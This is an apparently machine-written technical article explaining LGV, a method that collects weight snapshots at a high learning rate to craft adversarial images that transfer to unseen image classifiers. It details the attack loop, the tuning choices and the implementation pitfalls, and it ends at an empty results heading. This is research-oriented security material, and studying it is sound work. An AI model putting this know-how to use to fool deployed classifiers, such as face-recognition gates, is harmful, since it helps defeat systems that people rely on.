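# Collecting surrogate weights along a high-learning-rate training trajectory for transferable adversarial examples

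## Background: transfer attacks, surrogates and the learning rate

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine along with altered versions of it, then pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the prints. The app recognised the original but misclassified the altered versions, even though they were made without access to the app's model.

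In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts images to fool their own model, the surrogate, and hopes the images also fool a target model they cannot see. How often this works depends a good deal on the surrogate. One way to get a better surrogate is to take a trained image classifier, train it further with a large constant learning rate, save copies of its weights along the way and attack the copies together. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), short for Large Geometric Vicinity, proposed this method.

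### What the attacker has to work with

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) formally states the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier f and an image x that f classifies correctly, the altered image x′ = x + δ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the size of δ stays within a limit ε. Under the L∞ norm, size means the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 4/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the L2 norm, it means the Euclidean length of the whole change. The LGV experiments use both norms and are untargeted, which means an attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer.

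An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, and so can compute how each pixel affects its output, and black-box otherwise. Many black-box attackers can still send images to the target and use its answers to search for an image it misclassifies, but the transfer attacker here gets no answers. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) regard this no-query setting as the most realistic, and their attacker also does not know the target's training data or type of classifier. Such an attacker can still train a surrogate on public data, run a white-box attack against it, and present the resulting images to the target, as Katzir and Elovici describe.

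Gubri and colleagues follow the no-query rule when they craft images, but their attacker has two advantages. First, the surrogate and the targets were all trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, so the attacker has the targets' training data. Second, the appendix to *LGV* reports that they chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring success against the same eight targets they use for the final results, though on separate images. They picked one value for all eight targets, which limits this advantage, but an attacker without queries could not have made that measurement.

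The success rate is the share of crafted images that the target misclassifies, counting only images it classified correctly before the attack. Gubri and colleagues draw their 2,000 test images from those that all eight targets classify correctly, and average over three runs with different images, surrogates and random seeds. Other papers calculate the rate differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) crafted images on one copy of the Inception v3 network and tested them on a second copy trained from another random start. The second copy misclassified 46% of the images that fooled the first copy, and 51% of all the crafted images, including some it would have misclassified without the attack.

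The choice of test images also has a large effect on the measured success rate. Katzir and Elovici trained 100 target networks on handwritten digits, identical except for their random starting weights, and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. They then measured the share of targets that each example fooled. This share hardly varied among examples made from the same image (an average standard deviation of 0.02), but it varied much more over the whole collection (a standard deviation of 0.18). A batch of easier images would therefore give a higher success rate. They also argue that an attacker cannot tell in advance whether a particular image will work, which is a serious drawback for someone with only one try, such as at an airport's face-recognition gate.

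### I-FGSM, one pixel at a time

The LGV experiments run the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method". It is equivalent to the L∞ version of projected gradient descent (PGD), an observation that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits to Madry and colleagues.

The method needs a loss, written L(x; y, w): the negative logarithm of the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct class y. Training lowers this number and the attack raises it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Starting from x₀ = x, each step computes

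xₜ₊₁ = clip( Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ; y, w)) ) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π brings the result back into the ball of radius ε around the original image. Under L∞, it moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest value within ε. Clipping then brings every pixel into the valid range.

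Suppose a pixel has the value 252, with ε = 4 and α = 2.5, so its allowed band runs from 248 to 256. If the gradient at this pixel is 0.003, its sign is +1 and the pixel moves to 254.5, which is inside both the band and the valid pixel range of 0 to 255. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the changed image and gets 0.7. This is more than two hundred times larger, but the sign is the same, so the pixel again moves by 2.5, to 257. Projection onto the band brings it back to 256, and clipping to the valid range brings it to 255. If the second gradient had been negative, the pixel would have gone back to 252.

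In the LGV experiments α is a tenth of ε and the attack runs for 50 steps. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign therefore arrives at the edge of its band after ten steps, and the remaining forty only affect pixels that turn round. (The pseudo-code in the LGV paper leaves out the sign and adds α times the gradient itself, perhaps because it is meant to cover both norms. The standard definition of I-FGSM includes it.)

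### Why the attack overfits its surrogate

I-FGSM is very good at fooling the model it runs on but much worse at fooling others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) crafted images with a limit of ε = 16/255 on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that the LGV paper also uses as its surrogate architecture. It compared ten steps of I-FGSM with the older FGSM, which takes a single step of length ε.

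| Model tested | FGSM, one step | I-FGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Nine more steps doubled the attack's success on the surrogate but reduced it on every other model in the table. The attack increases the surrogate's loss, but its success on a target depends on the target's loss, which is a different function of the same image. A single long step can follow only the broad slope of the surrogate's loss, which the models partly share, while many small steps can follow that loss in detail to a maximum that may exist only in the surrogate.

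Kurakin and colleagues, who saw the same pattern between their Inception networks, suggested that iterative attacks might overfit to the particular weights of the source network, but they did not test this. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack as dropping into poor local maxima, and *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also attributes the weaker transfer of multi-step attacks to overfitting. The term comes from training, where a network can fit its training images so closely that it does badly on new ones. In an attack, the adversarial image is fitted to a single surrogate and can likewise do badly on other networks.

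Demontis and colleagues put the dependence on two losses into a formula. Assume that the change to the image is small enough for the target's loss to be nearly linear around x. An L2 attack of size ε, crafted on the surrogate, then raises the target's loss by

Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ₓℓ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. An attacker with the target's own weights has cos θ = 1. With cos θ = 0.2 the same ε buys a fifth of the rise. The length of the target's gradient is out of the attacker's hands, so for a given ε the only thing left to improve is the angle, and that means choosing or building a different surrogate. The formula does not explain why extra steps hurt, since on a truly linear loss they would make no difference. For that one has to look at how the loss bends.

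### Training, and what "converged" means

A network gets its weights from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which resembles the attack with the roles exchanged: the images stay fixed and the weights move, downhill. Each step takes a small batch of training images (256 in the LGV work), computes the gradient g of their average loss with respect to the weights, and updates

w ← w − η·g

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Each batch is a different sample of the training set, so its gradient g is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole set, and the weights fluctuate as the loss falls. A larger η makes these fluctuations larger.

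Most practitioners add momentum, so the update follows a running sum v ← γ·v + g instead of the gradient g alone. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the LGV work, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its own size, while one that flips sign at every step mostly cancels out. Dong and colleagues applied momentum to attacks. Adding it to I-FGSM raised the success rate of images crafted on Inception-v3 against Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and this variant, MI-FGSM, has been a common baseline ever since.

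A constant learning rate is a compromise, because large steps make fast progress early in training but later keep the weights from settling. The rate is therefore usually lowered as training goes on. Gubri and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained their ResNet-50s for 130 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. After four cuts, the rate for the last ten epochs was 0.00001.

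"Converged" can then mean, fairly precisely, that the network has reached the end of such a schedule and that further steps at the final rate barely change its weights or its loss. The network may not have found the lowest loss available, and its weights could still move at another rate. LGV relies on this movement when it starts from the converged weights w₀ and resumes training at a constant rate of 0.05, five thousand times the final rate.

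### Weight space and the Hessian

A ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights. Its weight space has one axis for each weight, so each setting of the weights is a single point, and training traces a path through the space. The midpoint between two networks of the same architecture is also a network, though it may not classify well.

At a converged point the gradient is close to zero, so small moves change the loss mainly through its curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. For example, if a network has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is L = 50a² + ½b², the minimum is at a = b = 0, and the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving a by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, here 100, is the curvature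 in the steepest direction. The trace, here 101, is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace. In a real network the steep directions mix many weights, so finding the eigenvalues requires numerical computation, but they mean the same thing.

For the converged ResNet-50s, Gubri and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of about 558 and a trace of about 16,258. The trace is a sum over more than 25 million directions, so the average curvature is below 0.001. The steepest direction is therefore far steeper than average, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

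Curvature also limits the learning rate. In the two-weight example, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. With η = 0.05, an initial a of 0.01 becomes −0.04, then 0.16, then −0.64, while b shrinks by 5% a step. Any rate above 2/100 makes the weights diverge along the steep direction. For a curvature of 558, the same rule gives a limit of about 0.0036, and momentum of 0.9 roughly doubles it. This is a crude guide, since batches are noisy and the loss of a real network isn't quadratic. But 0.05 is well above the limit and 0.00001 is far below it, so a converged ResNet-50 is unlikely to stay where it is when training resumes at LGV's rate. Experiments are needed to find out where it goes and whether flatter regions there help its adversarial examples transfer.

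### Refreshing batch normalisation

Changing a network's weights by hand causes a problem with batch normalisation that could invalidate any of these experiments. ResNets contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the network's internal signals and divide them by a standard deviation so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. During training, each layer computes these statistics from the current batch and also keeps a running average of them, which it uses at test time.

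A normalization layer's stored mean and standard deviation are correct only for the weights that produced them. For example, suppose a signal equals one weight times an input with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. With the weight at 1, the layer stores a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and its output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight is then set to 1.5 without updating the stored values, the signal has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5. The layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so its output has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5. The next layer was not trained on such values, and the error passes through dozens of layers.

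Averaging the stored statistics along with the weights does not solve this either. If two networks multiply a signal of variance 1 by weights of 1 and 3, the resulting variances are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but a network with the mean weight of 2 produces a variance of 4.

Changing a network's weights by hand leaves its batch-normalization statistics out of date, so they have to be recomputed by running training images through the altered network, with the weights held fixed. Gubri and colleagues do this with 10% of the training data each time an experiment changes weights by hand, because a surrogate with outdated statistics might fail for reasons unrelated to how good its position in weight space is. These updates take so much computation that, when tuning the size of random noise on the weights, they could use only ten noisy copies and had the attack cycle through them. Snapshots saved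 during ordinary training don't need this step because SGD training keeps their statistics up to date.

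## How the snapshots are collected

LGV collects its snapshots with ordinary training code. Gubri and colleagues describe the procedure as a short loop with six inputs: the starting weights w₀, the training set, the number of extra epochs, the number of snapshots K, the learning rate η and the momentum γ.

### The loop, line by line

1. Set w to w₀.
2. For i = 1 to K, carry out lines 3 and 4.
3. Train w with SGD for (epochs ÷ K) of an epoch, at the constant rate η and with momentum γ.
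4. Save a copy of w as snapshot wᵢ.

In the published ImageNet runs, w₀ is a ResNet-50 at the end of its 130 epochs of regular training. Gubri and colleagues took these trained networks from an earlier study of ensembles by Ashukha and colleagues. They train for ten more epochs and save K = 40 snapshots, so each pass through line 3 lasts a quarter of an epoch. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so with batches of 256 they save a snapshot every 1,251 weight updates, and the whole collection takes about 50,000 updates.

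The collection phase uses a learning rate of η = 0.05, half the initial rate of 0.1 in regular training. Momentum stays at 0.9, and the batch size and weight decay are also unchanged, so the phase differs from regular training only in its learning rate and length.

The higher learning rate also strengthens weight decay, which adds a small multiple of each weight (0.0001 in these runs) to that weight's gradient. This pulls every weight towards zero, with a strength proportional to the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05 with momentum of 0.9, weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 8% of their size over the ten epochs. At 0.00001, the final rate of regular training, it would shrink them by about 0.05% over the same number of epochs. In practice, the gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage and keeps the weights from collapsing towards zero, but weight decay still changes them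 alongside the fit to the training images.

Each pass through line 3 starts where the previous one ended, so the snapshots lie along a single path through weight space. w₀ is not one of them. The loop has no warm-up, and every snapshot goes into the surrogate, including the first, which is taken after a quarter of an epoch, while the network is still adjusting to the sudden change in learning rate.

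Gubri and colleagues published their code and models on GitHub. Torchattacks, an open-source collection of attacks for the deep-learning library PyTorch, includes a second implementation, whose default settings match the paper's. This implementation creates one SGD optimiser for the entire run, so momentum carries over from one snapshot to the next. The carry-over has little effect, because momentum of 0.9 mostly averages over the last ten or so updates and there are more than a thousand updates between snapshots.

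That code also restarts the data loader, which serves the training images, for every snapshot and takes the first quarter of the batches. This can do serious harm if the loader doesn't shuffle the images, because the code then trains on the same quarter of them forty times. ImageNet's files usually sit in folders by class, so that quarter could contain only about 250 of the 1,000 classes. If the loader shuffles at each restart, every snapshot gets a fresh random quarter. Four consecutive quarters then don't add up to a full epoch, since any given image has about a 32% chance of missing all four, but this evens out over ten epochs.

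### What happens to the network

The network gets much worse at first and then partly recovers. Gubri and colleagues report that the training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 during the first extra epochs. This means that the probability the network gives the correct class, taken as a geometric mean over images, falls from about 39% to about 4.5%. Giving all thousand classes equal probability would produce a loss of 6.9, so the jump covers more than a third of the gap between the initial loss and that of uniform guessing.

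The 0.95 may be a test loss rather than a training loss. The same appendix lists 0.945 as the starting model's loss on test images, and the two numbers look like the same measurement. If so, the true jump in training loss is probably somewhat larger, because networks usually have a lower loss on images they were trained on.

By the end of the ten epochs most of the damage has gone, as these test-set figures from the appendix show:

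| Surrogate | Networks | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 76.14% | 0.945 |
| Starting model with random noise on its weights | 50 | 76.17% | 0.948 |
| Averaged model | 1 | 72.17% | 1.128 |
| All snapshots together | 40 | 70.83% | 1.310 |

The forty snapshots together are 5.31 percentage points less accurate than the network they came from. Ensembles usually classify better than their members, so a typical single snapshot is probably below 70.83%. The fifty copies in the random-noise row are also some distance from w₀, but they classify as accurately as the original at the noise size Gubri and colleagues chose for good transfer. The collection phase, by contrast, moves the weights to places where the network is a worse classifier.

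An attacker can accept the five-point loss in accuracy, which would rule out the network for most other uses, because the surrogate only has to supply gradients that point in a useful direction for the target. The surrogate is still about as accurate as two of the eight targets, VGG19 (72.36%) and Inception v1 (69.74%).

### Three meanings of "high"

How high a learning rate counts as "high" depends on what one wants to avoid. Gubri and colleagues distinguish three meanings in their appendix, after reviewers raised the question:

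- the highest rate at which the weights stay in their current local minimum;
- the highest rate at which the weights jump between local minima without the training becoming chaotic;
- the highest rate at which the training is chaotic but the numbers do not yet overflow.

A made-up example with a single weight helps to tell them apart. Suppose the loss has a narrow valley with curvature 100 and, some way off, a wide valley with curvature 1, and the weight starts near the bottom of the narrow one. By the rule from the two-weight example in the previous section, gradient descent can settle in a valley only if the rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.02 for the narrow valley and 2 for the wide one. At a rate of 0.01, the weight stays near the bottom of the narrow valley. At 0.05, each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by −4, so it leaves within a few steps and can settle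 in the wide valley if it lands there. At 3, it can't settle in either valley. It jumps about for as long as the slopes further out keep sending it back, but if they are too steep, its value grows until the computer can no longer represent it.

In a real network, by contrast, noisy batches keep the weights moving even in a valley that can hold them. This noise makes the snapshots differ from each other once the weights have reached a better region.

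Gubri and colleagues say that LGV needs a learning rate high enough for the weights to jump between minima but too low to make training chaotic. They chose 0.05, and they rule out chaos at that rate by testing higher ones. At a learning rate of 1, the attack's success rate on the ResNet-50 target collapses, which they attribute to chaotic training. Numerical overflow occurs only at 50, a thousand times the rate they chose. At 0.05 the loss jumps, which is the evidence that the weights leave their starting minimum.

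That second piece of evidence is weaker. A jump in the loss shows that the weights left the bottom of their valley, but the loss would also jump if they climbed the valley's wall and came down in another part of the same valley. Gubri and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write that their findings "(mostly)" exclude the view that the weights stay in the original minimum. They also report that the loss looks flat for about the first half of the straight line from the averaged model to the starting model. To establish that the two models are in separate minima, one would want to see a clear barrier on the rest of that line. Whether the minima are separate makes little difference to the attacker. The experiments do show that the weights move much further than they would at the end of regular training, and that the success rate rises when they do.

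### How much the exact rate matters

The exact learning rate matters little between 0.01 and 0.1, where Gubri and colleagues found reliable gains. They collected snapshots at constant rates from below 0.001 to 10 and attacked the same eight targets with each resulting surrogate. The gains fall off quickly below 0.005 and above 0.1.

Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 cuts the success rate on the ResNet-50 target from 95% to 9%, and the surrogate's own accuracy from 67% to 33%. That accuracy is still hundreds of times better than chance on a thousand classes, so the network has kept a good part of what it learned, but it is a very poor surrogate. Without the extra training, the starting model succeeds 45% or 54% of the time on this target, depending on the norm, so an attacker would do far better to skip the training than to run it at rate 1. Gubri and colleagues tentatively suggest that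 an excessive rate can make SGD converge to a local maximum of the loss.

Within the useful range of learning rates, the surrogate's accuracy can also fall without hurting transfer. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers accuracy further, from about 71% to 67%, while success on the ResNet-50 target stays at about 95%. One therefore can't choose the rate from the surrogate's accuracy, at least until that accuracy collapses.

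The fall at learning rates below 0.005 probably has a different cause. Gubri and colleagues suppose that low rates produce surrogates whose gradients overfit the starting model. This makes sense because if the weights barely move, all forty snapshots are nearly the same network, and attacking them is nearly the same as attacking w₀.

The lower edge is also close to the crude stability limit from the previous section, about 0.007 with momentum. The gains disappear at roughly the learning rates where the weights of a converged ResNet-50 could stay where they started. Gubri and colleagues do not make this comparison, and two similar numbers are weak evidence, but the match is what one would expect if the weights have to leave a steep starting point before the snapshots become useful.

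An attacker who has to guess the learning rate should guess low, because a rate ten times too high ruins the surrogate, while one ten times too low wastes ten epochs of computation. Gubri and colleagues also conclude that chaos is more harmful to LGV than failing to leave the minimum.

The best rate also depends on the target. Gubri and colleagues chose 0.05 for its results over all eight targets and both norms, and it suits the four targets from the ResNet family. Against Inception v1 and Inception v3, the best rate was 0.1 under both norms. They connect this to their analysis of the directions in which the snapshots differ, which found that the fine structure of those directions mattered less for the Inception targets. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't exploit the difference, but both rates lie inside the reliable range. Gubri and colleagues may have tuned the rate against the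 targets they report on, but this is less of a concern because an attacker who took half of the original starting rate would also have arrived at 0.05.

A high learning rate might also help, independently of distance, if simpler networks make better surrogates. Several studies have found that it acts as a regulariser, meaning that it steers training towards simpler networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) found that it leads to sparse features. *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (Gubri, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the LGV work, describes several attempts to find such an effect. Surrogates trained with an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights, transferred markedly worse than standard ones at every strength tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the same weight decay was best for both transfer and accuracy. Smaller architectures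 were not better surrogates either, as transfer was highest when surrogate and target were similar in size.

Gubri describes these preliminary experiments without giving figures. None of them tests a high learning rate directly, so they are evidence against the general idea that simplicity helps, but they leave open whether regularisation from a high learning rate does.

### Surrogates other than ResNet-50

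All the learning-rate results in the LGV paper come from ResNet-50 surrogates, and the Inception networks appear only as targets. The torchattacks documentation is easy to misread on this point because it says that 0.05 is best for ResNet-50 and that 0.1 "seems best for some other architectures". In the LGV paper, the 0.1 figure comes from a ResNet-50 surrogate attacking an Inception target, so it doesn't show which rate to use for training an Inception surrogate.

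For a different convolutional network trained with SGD, half of its original starting learning rate is a sensible first try, because the network is known to train at the original rate. This rule may not help for vision transformers. Practitioners usually train them with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so a rate that works for Adam is a poor guide to a good rate for SGD.

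According to the torchattacks documentation, the batch size can also affect the success rate, and a size other than 256 may call for a different learning rate. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient, so the weights fluctuate more at the same learning rate. Someone who cuts the batch to 32 to fit a small graphics card ought to lower the learning rate to compensate.

### Earlier sampling at a constant rate

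Holding the learning rate constant and treating the resulting weights as a sample is an idea from Bayesian statistics that predates LGV. Bayesian methods average predictions over the posterior, a probability distribution over settings of the weights given the training data, rather than looking for the single best setting. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network with 25 million weights, so the practical problem is to draw samples that roughly follow it.

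Gubri reports that Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) proved that, under certain assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate can sample approximately from the posterior distribution of the weights. The weights never settle, and over time they visit each region with a stable frequency. Tuning the training can make those frequencies approximate the posterior.

The mechanism is visible with one weight. Let the loss have curvature h around a minimum at zero, and let each batch add independent noise of variance s² to the gradient. A step is then

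w ← w − η(hw + noise)

The gradient pulls w towards zero while the noise pushes it away, and the two balance when the variance of w reaches

V = ηs² / ( h(2 − ηh) )

For a small learning rate η, the variance of the weights along a given direction is about ηs²/(2h), where h is the curvature and s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. The weights therefore spread further from the minimum in directions of low curvature and at higher rates. With h = 1 and s = 1, raising η from 0.001 to 0.05 increases the typical distance from the minimum by a factor of seven, from about 0.02 to 0.16. Adding random noise of equal size to every weight would not reproduce this dependence on curvature.

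The formula fails when ηh exceeds 2, because it gives a negative variance. The weight then diverges from the minimum instead of forming a stable cloud around it. For the steepest direction of a converged ResNet-50, with h = 558 and η = 0.05, ηh is about 28. So the theory cannot describe LGV's weights as a cloud around their starting point. At best, it describes how they move once they have reached a flatter region.

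Later work turned constant-rate sampling into practical tools for large networks. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA, 2018) averages the weights along the path of SGD to get a single, more accurate network. SWA-Gaussian (SWAG, 2019) also records how the weights vary around that average, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws new networks from it. Subspace inference (2019) restricts the Bayesian calculation to the few directions in which the saved weights differ. Gubri and colleagues name all three as inspirations and adapted their training code from the subspace inference code.

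On ImageNet, the version of SWAG that Gubri used closely resembles LGV. It starts from a ResNet-50 in the same collection of trained networks and runs ten extra epochs with the same batch size. But its constant learning rate is 0.001, which is fifty times lower than LGV's and well below the 0.005 at which LGV's gains shrink.

Gubri and colleagues also had a Bayesian surrogate of their own before LGV. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the attacker's ignorance. Suppose the attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and roughly its weight decay, but not its weights. The unknown weights are then like a random draw from the posterior, and the best adversarial image is the one that makes the correct class least probable on average over that distribution:

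δ* = argmin E[ p(y | x + δ, θ) ], with θ drawn from the posterior and δ within the limit ε

To approximate the average, Gubri and colleagues drew sample networks with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which divides training into cycles. Each cycle starts at a high learning rate, which carries the weights to a new region, and then lowers the rate. The method saves networks only when the rate is low, and at that stage it also adds noise to the updates. With I-FGSM under the L∞ norm on ImageNet, matching this surrogate's success on other ResNet-50s took between four and five independently trained ResNet-50s, which needed two and a half times as much computation to train.

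| On ImageNet | Starts from | Rate when saving networks | Epochs | Networks for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cSGLD | Random weights | Low end of each cycle | 45 per cycle | 3 saved per cycle |
| SWAG | Converged ResNet-50 | 0.001, constant | 10 | As many as wanted, drawn from the fitted Gaussian |
| LGV | Converged ResNet-50 | 0.05, constant | 10 | The 40 snapshots themselves |

LGV saves its networks while the learning rate is still high, whereas cSGLD uses the high rate only to move through weight space and saves networks after the weights have settled. LGV's choice is hard to justify from a Bayesian point of view, because samples from a good approximation to the posterior should predict well together, and LGV's snapshots predict worse than the single network they started from.

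LGV uses a higher learning rate than the methods that inspired it, which lowers accuracy. Gubri and colleagues describe this as a key difference. The earlier methods were designed to improve accuracy or calibration (how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right), so a run whose learning rate lowered accuracy by five points would have counted as a failure.

LGV also drops the statistical modelling that came with those methods, and this choice received at least some testing. Gubri reports that the shortcomings of SWAG surrogates motivated LGV, and that in preliminary experiments, applying SWAG or subspace inference to the LGV snapshots made their adversarial examples fool the target models less often. SWAG replaces the weights that training visited with new draws from a Gaussian fitted to them.

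## How the snapshots are attacked, and the original results

The attacker now has forty ResNet-50s and one image to alter. Each step of I-FGSM uses one gradient, which can come from one snapshot at a time, from all forty together, or from a single network whose weights are the mean of the forty. As before, the attack then takes the sign of the gradient, moves every pixel by α, projects and clips.

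### Three sources for the gradient

Write gₜ for the gradient at step t. In the cycling attack it comes from one snapshot, and s(t) is the number of the snapshot whose turn it is:

gₜ = ∇ₓL(xₜ; y, wₛ₍ₜ₎)

The full-ensemble attack computes the gradient on all K snapshots at every step and takes the mean:

gₜ = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(xₜ; y, wₖ)

The attack on the averaged model takes the mean first, over the weights, and then computes one gradient:

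gₜ = ∇ₓL(xₜ; y, w̄), with w̄ = (1/K) · Σₖ wₖ

The main cost is the number of backward passes, the computations that trace the loss back through a network to the pixels. With 40 snapshots, 50 steps and four bytes per weight, the costs for one image are:

| Attack | Backward passes per step | Over 50 steps | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 50 | 40 networks, about 4.1 GB |
| Full ensemble | 40 | 2,000 | 40 networks, about 4.1 GB |
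| Averaged model | 1 | 50 | 1 network, about 0.1 GB |

The attacker must also update the averaged model's batch-normalisation statistics once before the attack. Averaging saves memory during collection as well, because the attacker can keep a running mean of the weights instead of storing snapshots. Gubri and colleagues recommend the averaged model to attackers who can hold only one network in memory, and they show that its gradient matches the full ensemble's to a first approximation.

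All their results for "LGV" come from the cycling attack. They did not run the full-ensemble attack themselves, because they wanted every surrogate to use the same amount of compute at attack time, and the single starting model gets 50 backward passes per image.

The torchattacks implementation lets the user choose how many snapshots to use at each step, from one (the default) to all of them. Its documentation recommends using all of them for single-step attacks such as FGSM, because with the default setting these attacks would use only one snapshot.

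When several snapshots contribute, this code averages their logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, rather than the gradients of their losses. Suppose there are two classes, and snapshot A scores the correct class 6 points above the other, while snapshot B scores it 2 points below. If the attack averages loss gradients, each snapshot's gradient is multiplied by one minus the probability it gives the correct class, which is 0.0025 for A and 0.88 for B. B's factor is about 350 times A's, although B is already fooled and the attack has nothing left to gain on it. If the attack averages logits, the mean margin is 2 points and both snapshots have the same factor, 0.12. Averaging logits takes more memory, because the code has to keep the intermediate signals of all forty networks until the backward pass, whereas an attacker who averages loss gradients can compute them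 one at a time and add them up.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) attacked one network per step before LGV did, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, and called this a longitudinal ensemble. They made variants of a single trained network, called ghost networks, by randomly disturbing its internal signals, and used a fresh one for each step. With I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 and a limit of 8/255, examples made on the undisturbed network fooled other models 16.3% of the time on average. The rate was 8.4% with one fixed ghost network. Attacking ten ghost networks in turn, for the same number of backward passes, raised it to 23.4%, and fusing ten at every step raised it to 28.8% with ten times the computation. A set of networks can therefore make a good surrogate even when each member is a poor one, and this is also true of LGV's snapshots.

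### Fifty steps with forty snapshots

In the main L∞ experiment, ε is 4/255 and α is a tenth of that. On a scale from 0 to 255, each step changes a pixel's value by 0.4, and the total change is at most 4.

The attack first shuffles the snapshots. If the new order begins w₁₇, w₃, w₃₁, step 1 computes the gradient of w₁₇'s loss at the original image and moves every pixel by 0.4. Step 2 computes the gradient of w₃'s loss at the altered image and moves every pixel again, and step 3 does the same with w₃₁. After step 40, the attack has used every snapshot once. Steps 41 to 50 use the first ten snapshots again in the same order.

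The cycling attack moves a pixel further the more the snapshots agree on its direction, while the full-ensemble attack moves it to the edge of its band even if only a small majority of them agree. Suppose 22 snapshots have a positive gradient at a pixel and 18 have a negative one, and, for simplicity, that the signs don't change as the image changes and all the gradients are the same size. In the first forty steps of the cycling attack, the pixel goes up 22 times and down 18 times, so it ends 1.6 above its original value, unless it hit the edge of its band on the way. In the full-ensemble attack, the mean gradient is positive at every step, so the pixel reaches the edge at +4 after ten steps and stays there.

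The attack that averages gradients also lets a snapshot with unusually large gradients determine the sign of the mean by itself. This can't happen in the cycling attack, which takes the sign of each snapshot's gradient separately, so every snapshot moves the pixel by the same 0.4.

The snapshots used in the last steps of the attack influence the result more than the others. Ten steps of 0.4 add up to 4, so if the last ten gradients all point the same way, they can move a pixel from the edge of its band back to its original value, undoing the previous forty steps. The last ten snapshots are also the ones the attack uses twice. Without the shuffle, they would be w₁ to w₁₀, which come from the first two and a half epochs, when the network is still recovering from the jump in learning rate. The shuffle gives every snapshot the same chance of being among these ten.

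### The printed algorithm and the code

The pseudo-code that Gubri and colleagues print has two mistakes. One is that it omits the sign function. Without it, the attack would hardly change the image. If a pixel's gradient were 0.01 at every step, fifty steps would move the pixel by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255, and saving the result as an ordinary image file would round the change away. Their attack fools another network 45% of the time with the starting model alone, which such a small change would not do, so their experiments almost certainly used the sign function.

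The Torchattacks code does use it, because its LGV attack runs the library's standard I-FGSM. An L2 attack usually divides the gradient by its length, so that every step has length α.

The other error is in the numbering. The pseudo-code numbers the steps from 1 and picks snapshot "i mod K", the remainder when the step number is divided by K. With 40 snapshots, the remainder at step 40 is 0, which selects w₀, the starting model, which isn't part of the collection. An attack that followed the pseudo-code exactly would use the starting model once and never use the last snapshot in the shuffled order. Torchattacks avoids the problem by counting from zero.

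That implementation also differs slightly from the printed algorithm, which shuffles the snapshots for every image. The library shuffles them only once, when it first builds the attack, and its counter carries on from one batch of images to the next. With 40 snapshots and 50 steps, the second batch therefore starts at the eleventh snapshot and the third at the twenty-first. The ten snapshots that get used twice change from batch to batch, and the pattern repeats every four batches.

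The library wraps the forty networks so that the rest of the code can treat them as one, and it switches to the next network each time the attack runs the model. This makes it easy to combine LGV with other iterative attacks. However, an attack that runs the model several times per step would use several snapshots in each step instead of one.

### Results against eight targets

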